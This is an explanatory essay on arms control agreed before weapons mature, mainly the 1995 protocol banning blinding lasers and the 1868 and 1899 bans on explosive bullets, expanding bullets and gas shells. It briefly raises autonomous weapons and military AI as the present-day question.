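# Arms control agreed before weapons mature, and whether military AI still allows it

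## What counts as controlling a weapon before it is mature?

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them. The EUNPDC, a European Union network of research institutes, says arms control usually aims for a stable balance between military powers and a slower arms race. Most agreements concern weapons that armies already own, but a few were made before the weapons were deployed or used. In 1971 states agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, where nobody had put any, and in 1995 they banned lasers built to blind soldiers before any army had used one in battle.

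Controlling a weapon early is attractive because no war plans or local jobs depend on it yet. But at that point little is known about what the weapon will do, so it is hard to show that it deserves a ban or to define what the ban should cover. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* and called it the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that early on, while people can still steer a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify steering it, and that by the time the harm is clear, control "has become costly and slow".

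Collingridge used the car as an example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and drove cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known but hard to undo. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, one reason is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control. With weapons, those groups include the armed services and the manufacturers.

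Rules on weapons have usually come late. Kühn points out in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (2019) that states took almost 25 years to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Their arrangement for limiting missile exports came nearly 50 years after the first long-range rocket launches.

The dilemma is weaker than it sounds because, as Croy argues, some technologies' effects are easier to predict than others. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. The same is true of weapons. In 1971 everybody knew what a nuclear warhead did, wherever it was placed, but the effects of a new way of injuring people are harder to predict. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past attempts to restrict weapons, observe that countries understood what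 bombing from the air could do to civilians before it happened, but understood the full horror of poison gas and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them.

If states learn more about a weapon as they grow more attached to it, there may be a period when they can foresee it well enough to define it but do not yet value it so highly that they refuse to limit it. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, puts the best moment very late, when a battle-ready version seems imminent. Before that, governments tend to dismiss the problem as science fiction. The post relies mainly on one case, blinding lasers, which is weak evidence for a general rule about timing.

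### The stages of a weapon's life

A weapon passes through research, development, testing, production, deployment and use, and a treaty can restrict it at any of these stages. The weapon is mature once it works reliably enough for armed forces to produce it, field it and build it into their plans.

Arms control treaties seldom ban research. The 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, is unusual in forbidding its parties to research nuclear explosive devices. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies from development onward, so states may not develop, make or store germ weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the standard example of a treaty that controls production. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, it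 bans production, possession and transfer, and gives an international organisation intrusive powers of inspection.

Deployment means placing a weapon with operational forces. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 restricts deployment: it bars parties from putting nuclear warheads on the ocean floor but does not limit how many they build. The last stage is use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, reprints the central rules of the 1995 laser protocol as a precedent. These rules forbid states to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone, but they do not stop states from developing, building or stockpiling them.

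Preemptive arms control restricts a weapon by agreement before it is mature, deployed or widely used. Other authors use the terms preventive or anticipatory arms control, or *ex ante* regulation, and they do not all agree on how early the restriction must come. Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, applies the term to technologies or systems that armed forces have not yet introduced. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, classified rules by how much the weapon has been used in battle. Rules are *ex ante* if they come before anyone has fought with the weapon, *in media res* if the weapon is new and in limited use, and *post facto* if armies have used it widely for a sustained period.

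Blinding lasers pass Renic's first test. Expanding bullets belong in the middle category, because states banned them in 1899, when British troops had only recently begun to fire them in colonial wars. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 clearly came after mines had matured, so states had to get rid of existing stocks. By Scharre and Lamberth's figures, they have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines.

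Use in battle is a poor test of maturity for weapons meant to deter, however. Nobody has ever fired an intercontinental nuclear missile in a war, yet hundreds have stood ready since the 1960s. A limit on them would still count as early under Renic's test today, which is not what people usually mean by "early".

A weapon can be "immature" in three senses. It may be one that nobody can build yet. Space-based beam weapons for missile defence were at this stage when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. They were still there in 1987, when, as Altmann recounts, an American Physical Society study found that crucial parts would have to improve by several orders of magnitude. A weapon may also be possible to build but not yet deployed by any force. Blinding lasers were at this stage by the early 1990s, when, according to the ICRC post, a commercial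 sale was already in prospect. Or a weapon may be in the arsenal but little used in combat, like the explosive bullets that European states renounced in 1868.

A treaty deserves more credit when states forgo a weapon they could already buy than when they promise not to deploy one that is impossible to build. States give up very little by making the second kind of promise, and if the weapon never appears, physics may explain its absence as well as the treaty does.

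### Judging weapons in the laboratory

In Germany, preventive arms control is also the name of a research method. Kumst, in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* (2017), traces it to a late-1990s study by the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment and to work at several peace research institutes. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund and one of the method's main developers, traces its motive to the Cold War. He writes in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) that the hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the missile with several warheads each made the military situation more dangerous, and that reductions were very hard to negotiate once the superpowers had deployed them. The method therefore aims to examine a technology before it is deployed.

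The examination has four steps. Scientists first work out what the technology could physically do, such as how a weapon's effect would travel and what it would do to a target. Next they consider how armed forces would probably use it, including in unusual ways. Third, they assess these findings against three groups of criteria. The legal criteria are whether the weapon would undermine existing treaties or the rules of war, or serve as a weapon of mass destruction. The stability criteria are whether it would tempt a side to strike first, set off an arms race or spread to more countries. The last group covers dangers to people, the environment and society, including in peacetime. If the technology does badly on even one criterion, the fourth step is to devise possible limits and ways to verify them.

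In a 2005 study, Altmann applied this procedure to military nanotechnology and judged armed autonomous systems unfavourably. Telling a soldier from a civilian, or recognising that a wounded enemy can no longer fight, would require roughly human intelligence, and Altmann expected artificial systems to fall short of that for at least a decade. The forecast was cautious and held for that decade, but it gave diplomats no date to work with. This is Collingridge's problem again, because earlier assessments rest on less precise predictions.

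The threshold is also low, since plenty of weapons would fail one criterion out of ten. A government will want to know what it gives up by renouncing them. Kumst would have decision makers weigh the expected harm against the military's legitimate interest in better capabilities, which is closer to how states choose.

The method has a modest record. Altmann lists five military studies by or for the German parliament's office, which has published 188 work reports, and concedes that preventive arms control has not significantly slowed the general race in weapons quality. In an earlier paper, *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* (2020), Altmann says this was probably because states that felt threatened cared more about their own military strength than about organising security together.

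### The main cases

Scharre and Lamberth list more than forty attempts at arms control, from the laws of ancient India to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Roughly a quarter of them restricted a weapon before it spread, and several of those fit that description only loosely.

| Year | Agreement | Stage of the weapon at the time | Activity restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | St Petersburg Declaration | Explosive bullets existed; little use in battle | Use in war between the parties |
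| 1899 | Hague declaration on balloons | Balloons flew; bombing from them was crude and rare | Dropping projectiles or explosives, for five years |
| 1899 | Hague declaration on gas | No developed gas shells | Use of projectiles made to spread gas |
| 1899 | Hague declaration on expanding bullets | In recent British use in colonial wars | Use in war between the parties |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Mature weapons, none based there | Military bases and weapons tests |
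| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Mature nuclear warheads, none stationed in orbit | Placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon |
| 1971 | Seabed Treaty | Mature nuclear warheads, none fixed to the seabed | Placing weapons of mass destruction there |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Ground-based defences in place or under construction; space-based ones not yet possible | Deployment of fixed ground-based systems, within limits; development, testing and deployment of sea-, air-, space-based and mobile land-based ones |
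| 1976 | Environmental Modification Convention | Rainmaking tried in war; larger effects speculative | Hostile use |
| 1995 | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Working designs close to sale; none used in battle | Use and transfer |

The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed restrict where states can put weapons. The warheads were already mature, and states gave up the option of putting them somewhere new. A place is easier to define than a new kind of weapon, and easier to renounce if the old places serve well enough.

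Altmann's longer list of treaties includes the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the nuclear test bans and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Altmann speaks of "preventive elements" in them. The phrase fits because an agreement is often preemptive in only one of its clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, made states destroy stocks they already had and also forbade them to develop agents that did not yet exist.

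The ABM Treaty best shows the difference between ordinary and preemptive arms control. In 1972 the Soviet Union already had interceptor missiles around Moscow, and the United States was building a system in North Dakota. The treaty's limits on these ground-based defences were ordinary arms control, because they capped something both sides had or would soon have. Its preemptive part banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, including their development and testing.

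### Checking, cheating and the CCW

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It can involve inspectors on the ground, as with chemical weapons, but often does not. Under the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. Parties to the Seabed Treaty can take a suspicion to the UN Security Council. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way to observe whether a rival is complying.

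A complete ban on deployment is easier to verify than a limit on numbers, because a single deployed weapon is a violation and inspectors don't have to count. If only use is banned, inspectors have nothing to check until a war begins.

Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance to a militarily useful stock of a banned weapon. If a treaty has stopped development and testing, a state that cheats needs years and may be detected in that time, but if the treaty has stopped only use, the state may already have a stock. Software makes the problem worse. Scharre and Lamberth note that where the permitted and forbidden versions of a system differ only in code, a state could update the code after inspectors leave, far more easily than it could build more missiles.

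Lasers, rockets and most of chemistry are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. This rules out banning the technologies themselves, but states have often managed to ban a particular application. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not those that only dazzle them temporarily.

That protocol belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention is a framework, and its restrictions are set out in separate protocols, each for one kind of weapon. Protocol I covers fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, Protocol II mines, Protocol III incendiary weapons, Protocol IV blinding lasers, and Protocol V, from 2003, explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest, so members can restrict another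 weapon without renegotiating the older protocols. The convention has no formal verification regime.

In practice, CCW members decide by consensus, so one determined state can block a new protocol. Altmann judged in 2020 that limits on autonomous weapons (those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) were unrealistic in the CCW because militarily important states opposed them. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions had already negotiated their treaties outside it. Members did reach consensus on blinding lasers, adopting Protocol IV at the convention's first review conference.

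## How were blinding lasers banned before they were used in battle?

CCW members adopted Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, at a conference in Vienna on 13 October 1995. Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, but few other governments showed interest for most of the next two decades. The United States opposed a ban until six weeks before the protocol's adoption.

### How a laser blinds

Even a low-energy laser can blind, because the eye focuses light. Visible and near-infrared light (roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres) passes through the cornea and lens and lands on a tiny spot of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that this focusing makes the light at least 100,000 times more intense, enough to burn the retina. A very short pulse also creates a shock wave that bursts blood vessels, and the blood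 pools beneath the retina or in the clear gel in front of it. Even a burn at the edge of the retina can bleed into the centre and block vision. Doctors had no treatment for the damage. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes a researcher accidentally hit by a laboratory laser, who heard "a distinct popping sound" before streams of blood obscured the view.

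Soldiers had little protection against blinding lasers. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light. Goggles block only the wavelengths their makers planned for, and a laser can emit several. A protective shutter would have to close within trillionths of a second.

A laser that only dazzles is hard to distinguish from one that blinds. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the negotiations, points out in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a beam that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

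Blinding lasers needed no new science. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and Human Rights Watch found that some of these devices differed little from laser weapons in their technical specifications. In the early 1980s the Royal Navy fitted some warships with a "Laser Dazzle Sight", which Doswald-Beck counts as the only blinding laser that any force had deployed. The US Army was developing a close-combat laser called C-CLAW to blind tank periscopes and other sensors at 1.6 kilometres. It could also blind soldiers. The Army dropped the project when it ranked its research by priority, according to *Blinding-ray cancelled*, a 1984 news agency report by NZPA-AP.

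Blinding lasers may have been used in battle before the ban. US military intelligence, quoted by Human Rights Watch, judged laser eye injuries "highly probable" in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, based on reports of injuries and on purchases of lasers apparently meant as weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of one eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the ICRC described the soldier as one of the first known victims of a blinding weapon, but an ordinary rangefinder can cause the same injury. It is safer to say that states banned the weapon before any army had fielded it in significant numbers.

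### Twenty years of indifference

Sweden raised the issue of laser weapons at the 1970s talks on the laws of war and at the conference that produced the CCW, but got very little support. In October 1986 it tried again, with Switzerland, at the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet Red Cross societies. Their draft resolution would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states that were interested in such weapons opposed it, and there was hardly any debate because, as Doswald-Beck recalls, most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Swedish proposals at the United Nations in 1986, 1987 and 1988 also failed.

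The US Army's chief lawyer set out the opposing case on 29 September 1988, in an opinion that the ICRC's online casebook reprints as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The laws of war forbid weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", but they allow soldiers to kill each other. Shells, mines and bullets also blind people, and unlike lasers they often kill them, so the lawyer judged a laser wound more humane. The lawyer added that a beam aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, and that it would be odd to protect another soldier walking ten metres away. The lawyer also took Sweden's failures as evidence that blinding lasers were legal, since no new rule would be needed if they were already illegal.

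The ICRC meanwhile held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to look into the facts. At the first, the experts discussed whether anybody was likely to manufacture such weapons, and at the second they studied the technical and medical questions. At the third they compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to be blind than dead. The last meeting brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity. They could not agree whether blinding by laser was already illegal, but most of them wanted a treaty, preferably a new CCW protocol.

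Human Rights Watch later gave two replies to the claim that it is better to be blind than dead. First, about half of the wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, but a blinded soldier never recovers. Second, armies would probably shoot the people they had blinded, since the weapon was meant to make killing easier.

The campaign against blinding lasers got its opportunity in February 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW because its rules on mines were failing. Sweden pressed until the terms of the conference allowed for a new protocol, though most governments worried that lasers would distract from mines. When delegates discussed lasers in August 1994, 12 of the 13 states that spoke supported a ban.

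The following month the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*. Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave readers an image of blinding when there were almost no laser victims to show. ICRC staff made their case to government ministries, and the World Medical Association and several veterans' groups joined the call for a ban. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 states backed a protocol and only the United States opposed having one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). Because the CCW worked by consensus, US opposition alone could have stopped a protocol.

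### The reversal of 1995

That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer, exhibited the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco advertised in its sales leaflet that the device could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. According to the specifications, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. It weighed 33 kilograms with its tripod.

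The US Army was about to buy a smaller weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M-16 rifle and was officially meant to find and disable enemy sights and sensors. The Army said it could also burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of this and nine other American laser programmes, drawing partly on an Army legal review it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It judged that all ten could blind people. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further ICRC contacts with prompting a high-level Pentagon study. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry asking for a policy against deliberate blinding.

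The Army signed the LCMS production contract on 31 August. Human Rights Watch puts the order at 50 prototypes for $16.8 million, while the Associated Press reported 20 weapons for $12 million in a Roanoke Times story, *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). On 1 September, Perry announced that the department "prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations for a ban.

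The Army did not think the statement affected the LCMS, whose official target was equipment. Human Rights Watch read it the same way and suspected that officials had worded it to protect the programme. But on 5 October Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered the Army to stop. General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, complied but protested that the weapon was "fully consistent with past and present Department of Defense policy". The Army had already spent $23 million on it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. The Pentagon announced the cancellation on 12 October, and its spokesman spoke of a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

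White gave his order on the day delegates in Vienna settled the protocol's wording. China had not disclosed its position before the conference, but it said at the first session that it was ready to negotiate, and it welcomed the result at the end. By 1996, when Doswald-Beck was writing, Norinco seemed to have taken its laser off the market.

### What the protocol says

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, a phrase taken from Perry's statement. Delegates disagreed about what it meant. France understood "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose. The United States said the word also covered weapons for which blinding was only one purpose. At the ICRC's urging, delegates wrote this broader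 meaning into the text, so the ban covers weapons designed to blind as their "sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions".

The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids parties to transfer the weapons to any state or group. Austria had argued for this clause because a party might otherwise supply a country that had not joined. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate.

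Article 2 concerns all other military lasers. Parties must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently with them, for example by training their troops. An earlier draft would have prohibited using laser beams against eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded somebody with a rangefinder would face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding rather than about possible war criminals. The final text puts the duty on the state instead of the soldier.

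Under Article 3, blinding is not a violation if it is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. A small group of delegations added the words about optical equipment in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. Arkin called them a loophole that left only the naked eye protected. Doswald-Beck reads them more narrowly. If a beam aimed at an electronic sensor blinds somebody nearby, that is incidental, but blinding someone by aiming at their binoculars is hard to call incidental, because the beam does nothing to the binoculars. Her reading makes sense of Article 3, but Article 1 still doesn't protect people looking through binoculars, who were among the most likely targets.

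Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a loss of vision that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. It sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The United States had proposed the stricter figure of 20/400.

Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that the chart was the wrong test. It measures blur, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether somebody had broken the rule, and one said that its weapons designers needed it. The article also measures sight with both eyes, so the American who lost the use of one eye in the Gulf War would not count as permanently blind if the other eye still saw normally.

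The protocol has no verification measures. Austria proposed a mild article requiring parties to consult each other about compliance problems, and India strongly supported it, but the negotiators ran out of time. They also intended the rules to apply in civil wars. They recorded this in a committee report but not in the protocol itself, because they had planned to borrow the wording from the revised landmine rules and the talks on those rules broke down.

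The ban still allows nearly everything that armed forces wanted from lasers. They may use rangefinders, target markers, and lasers that damage sensors or burn through aircraft or missiles. They may also use dazzlers, as long as these are not designed to cause permanent injury.

### Why states agreed

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV as a precedent, so it matters why it succeeded. Many explanations start with the weapon's low military value. Watts notes that a laser needs a clear line of sight and reaches few targets that a bullet cannot. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed people in the American programmes, added that the operator could not easily tell whether a shot had hit. The group was campaigning for a ban, but the Pentagon came to much the same view. Jan Lodal, a senior policy official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for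 blinding people.

Tactical laser weapons had supporters in a few offices of the US military but none at the top. By some estimates the country had spent more than $400 million on them. The Marine Corps ranked a laser for use against enemy optics fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the Army objected to losing the LCMS. But no service had built its tactics around lasers, and in July 1995 the Army admitted that it still had no specific doctrine for using them.

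The ban's narrow definition probably helped secure agreement as much as the weapons' low value did. Since January the stated American objection had been that a ban could threaten legitimate lasers, and the United States changed its position only with a formula that protected them. Perry devoted more of his statement to the usefulness of lasers than to the ban. France and Britain also supported the goal but insisted on wording that kept their rangefinders and anti-sensor lasers legal. Each country could sign without giving up a device already in service.

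The effect of revulsion is harder to judge. It persuaded the ICRC, doctors and dozens of governments, most of which had no such weapons to give up. It had not swayed the Pentagon's lawyers in 1988, who knew the medical facts, but it seems to have influenced officers later. In early 1995 Anthony Zinni, the Marine general commanding the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia, had three experimental lasers and forbade their use for dazzling or flash-blinding people. Lodal also said that blinding "seemed something that many people were uncomfortable with", though that discomfort was easier to act on when the weapon wasn't needed.

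Doswald-Beck gives much of the credit to the weapons that appeared for sale in 1995, because they ended the belief that blinding lasers were decades away. The dates only partly support this. Twenty-five states had already backed a protocol in January, before Norinco exhibited its laser in the Philippines. Arkin counts 37 by the time the Vienna talks opened, so the new weapons may have persuaded some of the later supporters. They probably mattered more in Washington. American soldiers relied heavily on optical sights, so they had a lot to lose without a ban if China was ready to sell portable lasers to anybody. And because neither weapon was in service, stopping them required little sacrifice.

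The evidence suggests that the campaign put lasers on the agenda, and that the weapons' low value and the protocol's careful wording then made it easy for the United States to agree. The protocol may deserve less credit for the weapon's absence, since militaries had dropped several of these lasers for their own reasons. The Royal Navy discontinued its dazzle sight and the US Army cancelled C-CLAW long before Vienna. According to a spokesman quoted in the Roanoke Times, the US Special Operations Command decided before Perry's announcement not to issue a laser gun called the Dazer. The spokesman did not know the reason but said the decision was not a direct result of the new policy. The LCMS is the best evidence that the movement towards a ban had an effect, because the Army had a signed contract and wanted to continue.

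### Compliance since 1998

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify it, according to an ICRC press release in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). By July 2015 it had 104 parties. Watts lists Iran, Egypt, Indonesia and both Koreas among the militarily significant countries that were still outside it at that date.

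No party appears to have fielded a laser whose declared purpose is to blind people permanently. Without inspections, this is weak evidence about what states may have in their laboratories or stores, where the protocol would allow them to keep such weapons. It is better evidence that the weapons have not been used, because hospitals would have treated the soldiers if large numbers had been blinded.

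Single incidents are much harder to judge. On 24 October 1998 a laser slightly injured two members of an American helicopter crew in Bosnia. The Pentagon told reporters in a *DoD News Briefing* (1998) that it could not say whether the laser was a weapon or a toy. It still did not know two days later. To prove a violation, someone would have to identify the device and show what its designers had intended.

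Most of the disputes have been about dazzlers. Human Rights Watch (1998) complained in the week the protocol took effect that the United States was still working on lasers meant to attack eyes, and that these would undermine the ban. American military lawyers have defended such devices, and The Army Lawyer (2006), the US Army's legal journal, carried an article entitled "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons". The dispute is over distance and power, because a dazzler can permanently damage eyes at close range.

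The Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a laser at one of its vessels, the BRP Malapascua, on 6 February 2023 and blinded members of the crew, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). Even if the account is right, it does not establish a breach of the protocol. The ban on use covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, and it applies only in armed conflict, whereas this confrontation happened in peacetime. In 1995 Austria proposed that the protocol should apply in peacetime too, and seven states wanted it to apply "in all circumstances", but the conference limited it to wars between states and civil wars.

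Some militaries have since deployed a different kind of laser, powerful enough to destroy a drone in flight, and Ukrainian start-ups are demonstrating their own versions, Chapple reports in *Magic Bullet?*. In February 2026 the US military used one in Texas to bring down a drone that turned out to belong to the American border agency (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). In August it used a laser to shoot down three Mexican cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*).

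These weapons are legal under Protocol IV because their purpose is to destroy aircraft. In wartime, Article 2 would still require their operators to take precautions to protect the eyes of anyone near the beam. But the protocol's negotiators were thinking mainly of rangefinders and rifle-mounted devices, and they let each state decide which precautions are feasible.

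## What became of the bans on new weapons agreed in 1868 and 1899?

The ban on blinding lasers had four early predecessors. In St Petersburg in 1868, states renounced explosive bullets. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they banned expanding bullets, shells made to spread poison gas, and the dropping of bombs from balloons. Armies still mostly observe the ban on expanding bullets. The ban on explosive bullets has weakened, the balloon ban expired after five years, and the gas ban collapsed in the First World War. Each ban applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and stopped applying if a state that hadn't joined entered the war.

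### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers designed a small bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had a version that would also explode in a human body. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country benefit from it. Tsar Alexander II therefore proposed a conference.

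The delegates argued in the preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, published by the ICRC, that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. They considered a weapon excessive if it needlessly worsened soldiers' wounds or made death certain. The parties therefore gave up every projectile under 400 grams that explodes or carries inflammable material. The weight limit exempted artillery shells. They also agreed to consult again if somebody drew up "a precise proposition" about later inventions.

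Nineteen states joined, by Watts's count, and not all of them for humane reasons. Some historians suspect that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford. In 1973 the legal scholar Frits Kalshoven saw no selfish motive, but in 1985 he wrote that Russia had been worried about its own troops. *‘Explosive Missals’* (2014), an article in *War in History*, uses diplomatic correspondence to argue that the British relied on advanced weapons to make up for a shortage of soldiers and did not want limits on them in imperial wars. The ban applied only between its parties, so Britain could still use explosive bullets in the colonies.

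The 1868 ban on explosive bullets weakened when armed forces found targets other than people. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules that would have allowed explosive bullets fired by or against aircraft. Several armies later deployed exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds, which weigh far less than the ban's 400-gram threshold, and argued that they were meant for light armoured vehicles. The ICRC maintains that firing such rounds at people is illegal. The United States accepts a ban only on projectiles designed to explode in the body. Watts reports that the original rule is now widely regarded as obsolete.

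Expanding bullets were less novel. Until the mid-nineteenth century most bullets were soft lead and flattened when they hit somebody, as Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, points out. Faster rifles needed bullets with a hard metal jacket, which often made a small, clean hole. British soldiers on India's north-west frontier complained that men they had shot kept charging. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet that spread open inside the body because its jacket left the soft tip exposed.

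The tsar's programme for the 1899 conference did not mention dum-dum bullets. Swiss and Dutch delegates raised them after a public outcry over the wounds they had caused in Sudan the year before. In *Against the laws of humanity*, Chas (2026) attributes the ban to both horror and self-interest. Russia was struggling to pay for new weapons. Other governments would lose almost nothing by giving up the dum-dum, because few armies except Britain's used it in combat.

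The evidence against the dum-dum was also poor. Paul von Bruns, a German professor, had reported terrible damage after firing expanding bullets into animal carcasses, but his were soft-nosed Mauser bullets made in Germany. Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, protested that the dum-dum was built differently. He also argued that a wounded soldier in a "civilized" war would lie down and wait for help, whereas a "savage" would keep coming and cut off your head. A Russian delegate called this contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. But Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who had appealed for the ban, also thought such bullets excusable against "fanatical barbarians".

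Only Britain and the United States opposed the 1899 ban on bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Like the 1868 ban, it did not cover colonial wars, but to use this exemption Britain would have needed separate ammunition for different enemies, which two British medical writers of the time dismissed as absurd. Even so, Britain went back to ordinary bullets for the Boer War of 1899–1902, and British newspapers praised the decision. Britain joined the ban in August 1907, after dropping all plans to use expanding bullets in combat.

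The United States never joined the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and its official manual on the laws of war still treats them as illegal only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury. Most other governments have taken the opposite position. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime, and in 2010 the court's members extended this to civil wars. Watts judges compliance to be relatively strong, with likely exceptions for cases such as hostage rescue, where a bullet that stays in its target is safer for bystanders.

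The 1899 ban on expanding bullets shows that states can give up a weapon already in service, but Britain gave up little. Surgeons pointed out at the time that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage. By 1914 Germany had a legal pointed bullet that tumbled inside the body and tore it badly, so armies could obey the ban and still inflict the kind of wound that had prompted it.

### Gas shells

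In 1899 Russia also proposed a freeze on new firearms, more powerful explosives and larger naval guns, and a ban on submarines. Delegates rejected or shelved each proposal because their armies and navies wanted the weapons. The Dutch, Swedish and Siamese delegates defended the submarine's torpedo as the natural weapon of small states. When the limit on explosives failed, the Russian naval delegate, Captain Scheine, suggested a ban on shells that gave off poisonous gas. An Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas. Scheine then narrowed the ban to shells whose purpose was to spread such gas, and the official French text narrowed it further to shells whose *sole* purpose was to do so.

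Nobody had a gas shell at the time, so supporters of the ban argued by comparison. They said gas resembled the poisoning of drinking water and would kill more civilians in a besieged city than ordinary shells would.

Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the 1899 ban on gas shells. He argued that no army had properly tested a gas shell, so delegates could not know whether it would win battles or cause needless injury. People could "vote intelligently" on the shell, he said, once somebody had built it. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and every navy now used them. He also saw no logic in worrying about suffocating soldiers when it was legal to sink a warship at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors.

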